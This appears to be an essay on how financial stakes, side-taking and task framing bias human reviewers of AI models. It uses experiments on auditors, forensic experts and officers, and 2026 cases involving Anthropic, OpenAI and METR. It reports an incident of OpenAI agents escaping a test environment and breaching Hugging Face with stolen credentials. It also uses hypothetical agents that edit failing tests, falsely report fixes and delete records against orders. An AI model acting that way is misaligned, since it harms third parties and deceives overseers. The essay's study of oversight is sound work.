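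Even competitive debaters, who regularly argue randomly assigned sides, shift toward believing the side they are given. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 of them at four international competitions. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters already thought that facts convenient to their side were more likely to be true, and that their side was more likely to win the debates in other rooms. Both shifts were about a quarter of a standard deviation. Neither raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros nor an hour of hearing the other side's arguments significantly reduced them. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about the facts but just as overconfident about their side. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the effect to debaters working harder to find arguments for their own position, which supports the lopsided-collection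 account.

If that account is right, paying AI evaluators a flat salary would remove one motive and leave much of the bias in place. An evaluator who spends the morning helping a product team to explain why a model is safe has been collecting arguments for one side, whatever the pay. (How much money and career prospects weigh on people inside AI companies is a separate question.)

### Forensic experts with the same files

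In some American trials, the prosecution and the defense each hire an expert to assess how dangerous an offender is. The psychologists Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues compared such assessments from 23 sexual violence trials in Texas. The prosecution's experts gave psychopathy scores about one standard deviation higher than the defense's experts, as Short recounts in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (2024). But lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them, so the two groups may have differed before anyone hired them. Murrie and Boccaccini point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2014) that only a true experiment can separate that selection from the effect of working for a side.

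They published such an experiment in 2013. The researchers offered practicing forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training in two standard assessment tools if they would come back later to score case files for pay. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 signed up and 108 returned three weeks later, believing that they were working on a real legal case. Each met for about 15 minutes with a supposed lawyer on the case, who claimed to represent the prosecution to a randomly chosen half of them and the defense to the rest. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the lawyer made realistic, slightly slanted remarks and hinted at more paid work. Everyone scored the same offenders and received $400 for the day.

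One of the tools was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which requires a good deal of judgment to rate personality traits. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the main cases about three points higher on its 40-point scale than those who thought they were working for the defense. Short gives the statistically significant differences as 0.55 to 0.85 of a standard deviation. The other tool, the Static-99R, mostly adds up facts such as age and past convictions. Its scores differed in the same direction, but by only 0.14 to 0.42 of a standard deviation, and these differences were not statistically significant.

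The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defense expert, as a court might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher on the psychopathy checklist than the defense's expert did. Ordinary scoring error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. Since the usual cutoff for psychopathy is 30 points, a six-point difference can put the same person on either side of it.

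Afterwards the researchers sent the experts their results and asked who was most vulnerable to this bias. Murrie, quoted in Pacific Standard, said, "Basically everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them." Public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones.

With the hint of future work, these experts had a small financial motive as well as a side, so this experiment can't separate the effects of the two, whereas the flat-fee condition did. The experiment's strength is that working professionals used their normal tools on real records and thought the result would count.

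Later tests have had mixed results, and none is a direct replication because they changed the case, the tools and the participants. In Short's first experiment, 82 participants read a police interrogation. Some also received material from the prosecution or the defense, and they tended to agree with the side whose material they received. In the second, all 38 participants received the defense's material, and reading about an expert witness's duty to the court did not reduce the bias. Two other teams tried to create the effect with identical letters from opposing lawyers. Otzipka and Volbert report in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026) that Sauerland and colleagues succeeded but Arbiyah and colleagues did not.

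Otzipka and Volbert ran a preregistered study in Germany in which 159 psychologists and psychology students assessed an ambiguous allegation of child abuse. Which side had hired them did not significantly affect how credible they found the allegation (p = .060), but it did affect which pieces of evidence they listed as most important (p = .047). Those p-values are too close to support a firm contrast, and participants had also read letters arguing their side's case, so any effect may not come from the hiring alone. Still, the study suggests that working for one side can affect which evidence a person considers important even when it barely affects their conclusion.

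### Moral seduction

Experiments like these last an hour or a day, whereas an auditor may keep a client for years. In their 2006 paper on auditor independence, Moore and colleagues tried to explain what happens over those years with their theory of moral seduction. They argued that pressure to slant a professional's conclusions builds gradually through many small accommodations, none of which feels like a breach at the time.

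The paper gives a four-year example. In the first year, an auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit. In the second, the client slightly exceeds that limit, and the auditor overlooks it because objecting would raise the question of why they didn't object the year before. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the two are covering up together. The auditor knows about the fraud by then, so the theory explains how people get into misconduct without implying that they never become aware of it.

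The theory relies on several better-established tendencies. People accept evidence for a conclusion they want and look harder for faults in evidence against it. They grow more committed to a course of action once they have defended it. Their views also shift toward the known opinions of the people they answer to, which for an auditor means the client and the audit firm's partners. Finally, they give more weight to immediate consequences, such as a client's disappointment, than to distant and uncertain ones, such as a lawsuit.

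Investigators who look for a corrupt motive will therefore often find nothing. At hearings in 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission wanted proof that consulting work for audit clients had tainted particular audits, and the accounting industry answered that nobody could point to a single case. If the bias is mostly unconscious, there will be no incriminating memo. But this also makes the theory hard to refute, since a lack of evidence is equally consistent with unbiased auditors. The experiments get around this problem by comparing groups.

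The 2006 paper contains no new experiment. It cites evidence from real audits, but studies disagree about whether large consulting fees biased auditors' judgment. The 2010 experiments support one part of the theory, that a role can slant a private opinion, but they did not follow anyone through a series of accommodations. The theory would predict that an AI evaluator who accepted a weak explanation for a model's odd behavior before one release will find it harder to reject a similar explanation before the next.

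### How far the evidence can be trusted

The main experiments are small, and the effect is weaker in more realistic settings. The auditors differed by eight percentage points, and the debaters' bias was about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may have chosen unusually divisive issues, or that journals may have published mainly striking results.

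The basic finding, however, is better supported than the signing-first effect. In 1995 Babcock and colleagues assigned students to one side of a legal dispute about facts, and after half an hour of preparation the students overestimated the strength of their own case. Spamann notes that another team replicated this in 2019. The experiments with law students and debaters, both much larger than the ones with advisers, also support it.

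A more serious objection is that none of the participants could go to prison or lose a license. Some scholars argue that lawsuits and the risk to a firm's reputation keep real auditors honest. Moore and colleagues reply that it would be a coincidence if pressures toward accuracy exactly cancelled pressures toward bias, especially since the pressures toward bias are usually more immediate. The artificial cases in these experiments also leave out real clients, repeat business and office friendships, so they could understate the effect as easily as exaggerate it. The field experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat is some evidence that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory.

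A difference between two sides also doesn't show which of them is wrong. Nobody knows the correct approval rate for the auditors' five cases, and those working for the investor may have been too strict. In the E-Settle experiments, which had an outside benchmark, both sides missed it. An AI reviewer who works for a rival company or a campaign group also has a stake in the answer.

### What this predicts for AI review

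Suppose reviewers are randomly assigned to work for either the team that built or sells an AI agent or a customer, and both groups read the same logs. If the findings carry over, the groups should disagree most about ambiguous behavior and least about clear violations. For example, if a coding agent edits a failing test, reviewers on the builder's side will probably find an innocent explanation more convincing than the customer's reviewers will. The groups should disagree less if an agent deletes a customer's records after being explicitly told to leave them alone, because that behavior leaves much less room for interpretation.

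The forensic research gives this prediction some support. The side that hired the expert mattered more on the psychopathy checklist than on the tool that mostly counts facts. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarizes a more direct test by McAuliff and Arter (2016), who studied 100 experts on witness suggestibility. The experts reviewed a police interview with a five-year-old that was either reasonably sound or full of suggestive questioning. The side that had hired them affected which points they planned to stress in court only when the interview was reasonably sound. When the flaws were blatant, experts on both sides concentrated on them. This is nearly the reverse of what the summary's title suggests.

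But which side those experts were on did not significantly change how they rated the interview's quality or the child's accuracy. Together with the German study, this suggests that being on a side may affect what reviewers mention more than the grade they give. A release committee could then receive a fair overall verdict but a one-sided selection of the evidence.

Research on the assessment tools themselves offers a closer parallel to a developer that tests its own model. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) compared studies of three tools for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, including the Static-99. The correlation between scores and reoffending was .37 in studies by the tools' own authors and .28 in studies by independent researchers. The gap is not proof of bias, because the authors may have used their tools more carefully. But anyone who relied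 on the authors' studies alone would have expected the tools to work better than they did when other people used them.

If the auditors' gap of eight percentage points applied to AI review, reviewers on the builder's side would approve about 800 more of every 10,000 borderline actions than reviewers on the customer's side. They could defend each approval individually, so a company would be unlikely to notice the pattern unless it gave the same cases to people on different sides and compared their verdicts and the evidence they cited.

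## What stakes do the people who judge frontier models have?

Most of the people who decide whether a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is safe enough to use or release are employees of the company that built it. The company pays their salaries, many probably own shares in it, and a negative verdict would delay the work of people they know. Outside evaluators have weaker financial ties, but they need the developer's permission to see anything important. These conditions should make motivated blindness common, yet in 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies publicly asked for a way to slow AI down. The evidence comes from company documents, outside reviews and news reports, not from experiments that isolate the effect of these stakes on safety verdicts, so any claim about that effect is an inference.

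### Who decides, and what they could lose

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation to the company's leadership, who decided. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided. Both companies have since changed their rules. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

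The people who decide whether a company can use a new model internally are affected by that decision too. Staff at these companies do much of their work with the newest models, so an evaluator who wants to hold one back is asking colleagues to use a weaker tool.

An employee's shares can be worth far more than a year's salary. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026 at $83 a share, and the Associated Press reported that the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. By December 4 the shares were about 45% above the offering price, according to Fortune. A hypothetical employee with 10,000 shares would have gained about $370,000 on paper in just over two weeks. Owning shares is also a reason for caution, because shareholders lose money if a release ends in disaster. But a delay has a definite cost now, while a disaster is uncertain and may be years away.

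A company loses more by delaying a release when it has competitors. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A release committee that asks for another month of tests may give a rival a month's advantage.

Belief in the mission is harder to recognize as a conflict of interest. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-minded developers should be among the leaders. An employee who accepts this has an ethical reason to dislike delay, because it helps companies that may be less careful. That employee could give up every share and still want the model to pass. The flat-fee advisers in the E-Settle experiment had no financial motive for their bias either.

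### Sixteen employees and one threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could automate AI research, an ability the company worried might speed up AI development dangerously. The model did so well on most of the tests for this ability that they could no longer rule it out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the survey in detail in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had given METR the survey questions and a summary of what happened afterwards.

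The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The most skeptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 0.1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%.

Eleven people chose that answer and five chose something else. Anthropic then messaged the five directly and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. Anthropic wrote in its risk report: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

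One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report and dropped the objection from its updated review.

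METR also criticized the survey's design. Staff could see from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to rule a higher risk level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which may have nudged people toward a low estimate. METR doubted that respondents could answer accurately, because software developers in its own experiments had estimated AI's effect on their work poorly. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option such as "Very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%.

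METR classed the follow-up messages as a minor issue. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure here. But one-sided questioning, which is part of moral seduction, can distort a result even without pressure. Suppose two respondents had misread the question in a way that made the model look more capable, and two others in a way that made it look less capable. Messages to the five would correct the first pair's mistakes and leave the second pair's in the count. The staff who sent the messages may have thought they were just clearing up confusion.

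Anthropic had reasons for its method. Its researchers know what an entry-level researcher does, and they had used the model. The company considered AI research the field it understood best and an early indicator for other fields, so a model that couldn't replace a junior colleague there was unlikely to be automating science elsewhere. But it admitted that such assessments would become "substantially more ambiguous in the future". METR replied that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing anybody, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

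In the end METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this mostly on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of such automation. It considered Anthropic's staff survey inadequate to establish the conclusion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was similarly alarmed that Anthropic had relied on the survey, but he accepted the release and thought every other company's system was worse.

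Anthropic had also included an internal survey in the system card (the report on a model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes with it) for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. It gave survey results in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and stronger model, as well. For the newest models, critics have focused on a different kind of evidence.

### Just under two

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold based on the speed of AI progress. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it when its models' overall capabilities are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's own contribution is a plausible cause of the change.

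In August, Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

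In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic intended as an early warning. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic's November decision that its newest model had not triggered the threshold, but he accepted the company's verdicts on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment.

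Whoever wrote the private report noticed the awkward possibility and wrote it down, even though a stake seems likely to matter most in a case like this, where the number was close to the line and the evidence allowed more than one reading. If anything went wrong, the problem was what the company chose to tell the public rather than blindness.

Anthropic was more forthcoming with investors. In early November, it stated in the registration document for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors can sue a company that hides a known risk, so here the financial incentive favored disclosure. The evidence had also changed since August, which may explain some of the difference.

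### Who lets the outside evaluators in

METR has reviewed Anthropic's judgments several times in 2026, on different terms. The two reviews with a right of veto are the one that covered the staff survey and the later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). For the third project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), evaluators worked inside the company.

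| METR's project | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication | What Anthropic removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review of the February report on automated research | The report, a private supplement and answers from staff | Could veto or redact | Nothing |
| Review of the August report on misalignment | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact | Nothing |
| Assessment of research speed, August to October | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

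Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that material had been redacted. It also listed, in general terms, the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers know that something is missing, but they can't check whether it supports METR's conclusions.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for this last project, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data. This arrangement removes the fee motive that Bazerman and Tenbrunsel saw in the credit rating agencies, but METR still depends on the developer. It can examine unreleased models and internal records only if the developer agrees, and an evaluator who wants to return next year has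 a reason to stay on good terms.

Developers have nevertheless been fairly open with METR. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR has also been willing to criticize developers. It called the evidence in one Anthropic report inadequate while Anthropic could still block publication, and Anthropic did not do so. Because Anthropic had let METR tell people that a review was under way, a veto would have been conspicuous.

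These are good signs, but they come from companies that agreed to take part. A developer that expects a bad review can refuse to give the evaluator access. Proposals to have someone other than the developer assign and pay evaluators are meant to address this problem.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An employee who talks to an outside evaluator may also be taking a risk. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

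In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak wrote that the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

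OpenAI said it fired the AI safety researchers over a "breach of trust". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "a thorough investigation" found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe what the researchers had disclosed.

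Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have good reason to protect its secrets even from an evaluator it has invited, and a researcher can break a rule while trying to help that evaluator do its job. Neither side has published enough to settle whether the dismissals were fair, but their effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on that. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement. A colleague who now hesitates before answering a question from METR still sees the problem just as clearly but is less willing to talk about it.

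In an earlier open letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. The Hill reported that six of them signed anonymously.

### The employees who spoke up

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its co-founders among the signatories. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. These leaders have as much money and reputation at stake in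 AI as almost anyone.

The letter was a fairly safe way to express concern. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters his company had helped shape its language. OpenAI also said, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world may at some point need to slow the advance of AI, so employees there who signed were agreeing with their boss. The letter asked for tools that governments might use later, not for any company to hold back a particular model. Even so, 267 people signed anonymously, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Some may simply value their privacy, but others may have expected trouble at work.

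In November, Axios reported stronger doubts in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The article appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when such comments could have cost the company's employees money.

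OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

The article shows that a number of well-informed people with a stake in these companies see danger in their products. It can't show what share of staff have these doubts, because it relies on two dozen anonymous sources rather than a survey, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter.

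### What this does to the blindness hypothesis

In 2026, the people with the most to lose warned about AI repeatedly and in public, so motivated blindness can't mean that people with large stakes are unable to see that their industry is dangerous. Their stakes may even make them more alert to danger, since a safety researcher's career depends on finding risks, and someone who joined a company to make AI safe will probably look for signs that it isn't.

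A narrower version of the hypothesis is still plausible, in which motivated blindness affects single verdicts on ambiguous evidence much more than general opinions. Someone who judges whether a particular model has crossed a threshold may have to delay a launch or tell a colleague that months of work have failed, which signing a letter about the future of AI doesn't require. The evidence also often leaves room for a comfortable answer. In the experiments on auditors and forensic experts, working for a side seemed to matter most where the rules or the evidence were ambiguous. A person could therefore sincerely believe that AI is moving too fast and still give their own company's model the benefit of the doubt.

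Anthropic's conduct fits this pattern. Its chief executive signed the letter in July, and in August the company reported an acceleration of "not yet" two. But the two positions are consistent if the company's estimate was honest, and the private report acknowledged the doubt. Another possible explanation is that executives see the danger clearly but continue because they expect a rival to take their place if they stop. Training people to notice their own biases would not change such a deliberate choice.

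An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could ask safety staff at several companies whether the industry is moving too fast, then have them all give an official verdict on the same borderline test results. Half would read that the results came from their own company's model, and half that they came from a competitor's. If the narrower hypothesis is right, even staff who think the industry is moving too fast should be more lenient towards their own company's model. Researchers could also ask staff privately for their best estimate of the risk and pay them for accuracy, as Moore and colleagues did with the E-Settle advisers. Staff who see the danger but feel unable to act on it should be franker in private than in their official verdict, while staff who are blind to it should give much the same answer both times.

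## Does the way a review task is described hide its ethical content?

A reviewer with nothing to gain can still miss the moral side of a decision if the task makes it look like another kind of decision. In experiments, adding a small fine or renaming a game has changed how people behave, though renaming has had inconsistent effects. Researchers have seldom checked whether people had stopped thinking about ethics. The closest real case to the mass review of AI output is probably the US Army officers who signed to confirm training that never took place. None of these people oversaw AI, so applying the findings to AI review is an inference. Three small pilot studies involved people who build or study AI, but they did not measure how well anyone oversees it.

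### From a cue to an unused value

Ethical fading starts with a cue, such as the question at the top of a form. In the invented case of the coding agent that edits a failing test, suppose the review tool shows a column of green ticks and the question "Do all tests pass?" The reviewer takes this to be a quality check, and so considers whether the code runs and is ready on time, but not whether the agent's report is true. The reviewer may care a great deal about honesty, and would refuse to sign a colleague's false report. But nothing in the task brings honesty to mind, so that value doesn't affect the decision.

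If Rees and colleagues are right that people never weigh considerations left out of a decision's framing, telling reviewers that honesty matters would achieve little, because they already agree. Changing a question on the review form might then achieve a lot. There is reason for doubt, though, because the signing-first effect also relied on a small change to a form, and it failed to replicate.

Rees and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Larrick and Blount, who gave people the same bargaining game under two descriptions. People were more generous and more willing to accept a poor outcome when the instructions described the moves as claiming a share rather than as accepting or rejecting an offer. Rees and colleagues also describe an exercise in which people are asked which of four investment funds to recommend, not whether any could be fraudulent. Most choose the fund with high, steady returns,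 whose figures match those of a large investor in Madoff's fraud. Gino was among the researchers who reported that result, so it needs independent confirmation, and some participants may not have known that such returns are impossible.

### When a fine becomes a price

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, studied how penalties affect this process. In their pollution scenario, participants played factory managers whose industry had agreed to cut its emissions. In two of the three studies, people who faced a weak penalty cooperated less than people who faced none. The second study suggested that this happened because the penalty made people see the decision as a business one instead of an ethical one. A manager who sees it that way can compare a weak fine with the cost of running the pollution controls and find that the fine is cheaper.

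On this account, the existence of a penalty affects whether people see a decision as ethical or commercial. If they see it as commercial, they weigh the size of the penalty when deciding whether to cooperate. A heavy fine can therefore restore cooperation without making people see the decision as an ethical one again.

Sooy (2016), in *How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance*, adapted the scenario and asked people directly how they saw the decision. Sooy recruited 480 participants online, with an average of 14 years' work experience. Some played a plant manager who had to run costly pollution controls at least 80% of the time. Others played an underwriter who had to disclose bad news about a company about to sell shares, and could state it clearly or bury it in legal language. After choosing, participants said what kind of choice it had been, with options including "economic",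 "ethical", "legal" and "personal".

Few people in either group broke the rules. But 65% of those who called the choice ethical went beyond the legal minimum, compared with 18% of those who called it economic or legal. Most of the second group did exactly what the rules required. An AI reviewer who opens every file on the checklist but never asks whether the agent's report is true would comply in much the same way.

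Sooy was also able to change how participants framed the choice. Some read that a manager who broke the rules would have to pay a fine and publicly admit fault, and others that the manager would pay without admitting anything. When the penalty fell on the manager personally, about 47% of the first group called the choice an ethical one, compared with 29% of the second, and 49% complied fully, compared with 32%.

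These are among the more direct measurements of a frame, but a serious weakness is that Sooy asked about the frame after the choice. Someone who has just given up a bonus to eliminate pollution has good reason to call that an ethical choice. In an additional condition where the admission of fault stayed private, more people saw an ethical choice, but they did not comply more. Fear of public embarrassment may therefore have caused some of the effect that the theory attributes to the frame. Every participant also faced some penalty, so the experiment can't confirm the 1999 finding that a weak penalty is worse than none.

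Other research on moral frames is in doubt too. *On the interpretation of bribery in a laboratory corruption game* (Banerjee, 2016) examined how moral frames and social norms affect bribery, but a replication with new data failed in 2026.

If the 1999 result holds, a company that deducts a few cents from a rater's pay for each missed violation might do worse than one that deducts nothing. The rater could come to treat a miss as a small expense and stop thinking about the person who will rely on the false answer.

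### The Wall Street Game

In 2004 Liberman, Samuels and Ross showed that a name alone can change behavior. Their participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Half played the "Wall Street Game" and half played the "Community Game", with identical payoffs.

The American experiment had 48 participants, who played seven rounds each. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold and colleagues, 2023), which summarizes such studies, reports that cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher under the name "Community". Liberman and colleagues also ran the game with Israeli pilots and their instructors. They asked people to predict from a player's reputation whether that player would cooperate. These people's predictions failed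 to separate cooperators from defectors, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the name. A company that relies on choosing conscientious reviewers may likewise underestimate the effect of the task's design.

Later experiments found smaller effects. In 2012, Ellingsen and colleagues found a difference of 18.5 points among 448 people. *Playing a different game* (Columbus, Münich and Gerpott, 2020) found a difference of about 11 points among 204 people. Several other teams found no difference, or a slight one in the opposite direction. Many of those teams compared a named game with an unnamed one, or used games for more than two players, so their experiments are not direct replications. Still, someone who knew only the 2004 experiment would greatly overestimate the effect of changing the label.

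Bernold and colleagues ran their own experiment with 188 people in groups of four. Each person had 20 points and could put any number of them into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. In a single round, people gave an average of 11.2 points when the game was called the Community Game and 11.5 when it was called the Wall Street Game, which is about the same. Over ten further rounds, in which people saw the results as they went, the averages were 11.2 and 7.4. But the experimenters used each name in only two sessions, and people in a session respond to each other, so an early chance difference could have grown.

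This experiment also comes close to measuring a value that people hold but don't act on. Before the games, participants made choices that showed how much they cared about other people's earnings. In the one-round Community Game, those who cared more also gave more, with a correlation of 0.64. In the Wall Street Game, the correlation was only 0.21, too weak to distinguish from zero in a group of 48. Ethical fading would produce this pattern, because people would still have the value but it would hardly influence what they do. However, once Bernold and colleagues accounted for what participants expected others to give, the remaining influence of participants' values was small under both names, with no clear evidence that it differed between them.

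Those expectations are the main rival explanation. A player who hears "Wall Street" may care as much as ever about being fair, but expect a selfish partner and defect in self-defense. Ellingsen and colleagues found that the name had no effect when players moved one after the other, so that the second player already knew what the first had done. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2020), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, varied whether the instructions described a move as giving or taking. The wording changed behavior in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the dictator game, where one person decides how to divide money and the other has no move.

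This makes it less likely that renaming AI review would improve it. A reviewer who decides alone whether to approve an agent's work resembles the person dividing the money more than a player in a prisoner's dilemma, because the reviewer doesn't have to guess a partner's next move. A name could still affect how strict reviewers are by changing what they think their colleagues or managers expect, but that would be conformity rather than ethical fading.

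### Measuring what is absent

Rees and colleagues extend their argument about large prizes to power. Negotiators with more power lie more often. Other scholars had explained this as negotiators deliberately taking advantage of their position, but Rees and colleagues suggest that power may instead hide the ethical question from them. As with the prizes, they infer ethical fading from the lying itself, which is consistent with either explanation.

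Fading is hard to test directly. Asking reviewers beforehand whether a case raises an ethical issue prompts them to think about ethics, and if they are asked afterwards, they may describe the decision in whatever way makes their choice look sensible. A researcher can partly solve this by interrupting some reviewers before they decide and, without mentioning ethics, asking them to list everything they are considering. If reviewers list honesty under one version of the form but not another, and their verdicts differ in the same way, fading becomes a much better explanation than calculation.

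### Signing for training that never happened

Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College published *Lying to Ourselves* in 2015. Officers commanding a company, a unit of roughly a hundred soldiers, had to certify that the soldiers had completed a long list of mandatory training. In a 2002 study, Wong had calculated that this training required 297 days a year, but a company had only 256 days available for it.

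An officer facing a shortfall of 41 days could either report that the unit had not met the requirements or sign for training that had not taken place. Wong and Gerras talked with officers of various ranks and concluded that false reports were common. Officers tended to bristle at the suggestion that they were dishonest, then described "checking the box" or "pencil whipping", which means filling in a form without doing the work. Wong and Gerras described many officers as ethically numb and explained this as "ethical fading". An officer's signature had once been a personal guarantee, but after hundreds of forms it had become an administrative step for getting a requirement off the list.

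Some of what the officers said fits this explanation poorly. They defended false reports by saying that the requirement was pointless or that they were protecting their soldiers' time. People who offer an excuse have usually noticed that something needs excusing. The officers may have made excuses at first and grown numb only after many repetitions. Or they may have known all along that the reports were false and seen no safe alternative. Wong and Gerras relied on conversations about past conduct, which can't show which account is right, and they did not measure what share of reports was false.

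The arithmetic is the most useful part for AI oversight because it doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. If a company expects a reviewer to clear 400 agent actions in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, the reviewer can do only 160, and appeals to integrity won't give them time for more. The other 240 approvals will record checks that nobody properly carried out, which makes the reviewer's report as misleading as that of the agent that edited its test.

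Unlike an officer, who knows whether the training took place, a person reviewing AI work who glances at a summary may sincerely believe that this counts as a review, especially if the company has never said what "approved" certifies. The reviewer could therefore certify something falsely more easily than an officer, and with less sense of having done wrong.

### Quotas, forms and severity codes

A quota also gives a reviewer something to think about other than the case. Rees and colleagues cite an experiment by Kern and Chugh (2009) in which negotiators who stood to lose were more willing to lie than those who stood to gain, but only under time pressure. A reviewer who is behind schedule and could lose a bonus is in a similar position, although nobody in that experiment was judging someone else's conduct.

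A rating form can hide an ethical problem by failing to draw a rater's attention to it or by giving the rater no way to record it. Suppose a coding agent's final message is clear and polite but falsely says that the bug is fixed. The rater sees this message and a form with items for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the category of any policy violation. If neither item leads the rater to wonder whether the message is true, the form has encouraged fading. Another rater may notice the falsehood but find no category for false reports about the agent's own work. That rater picks "none" or "other", so the company's data doesn't show the problem. Better training might help the first rater, but the second needs a form with a category for false reports.

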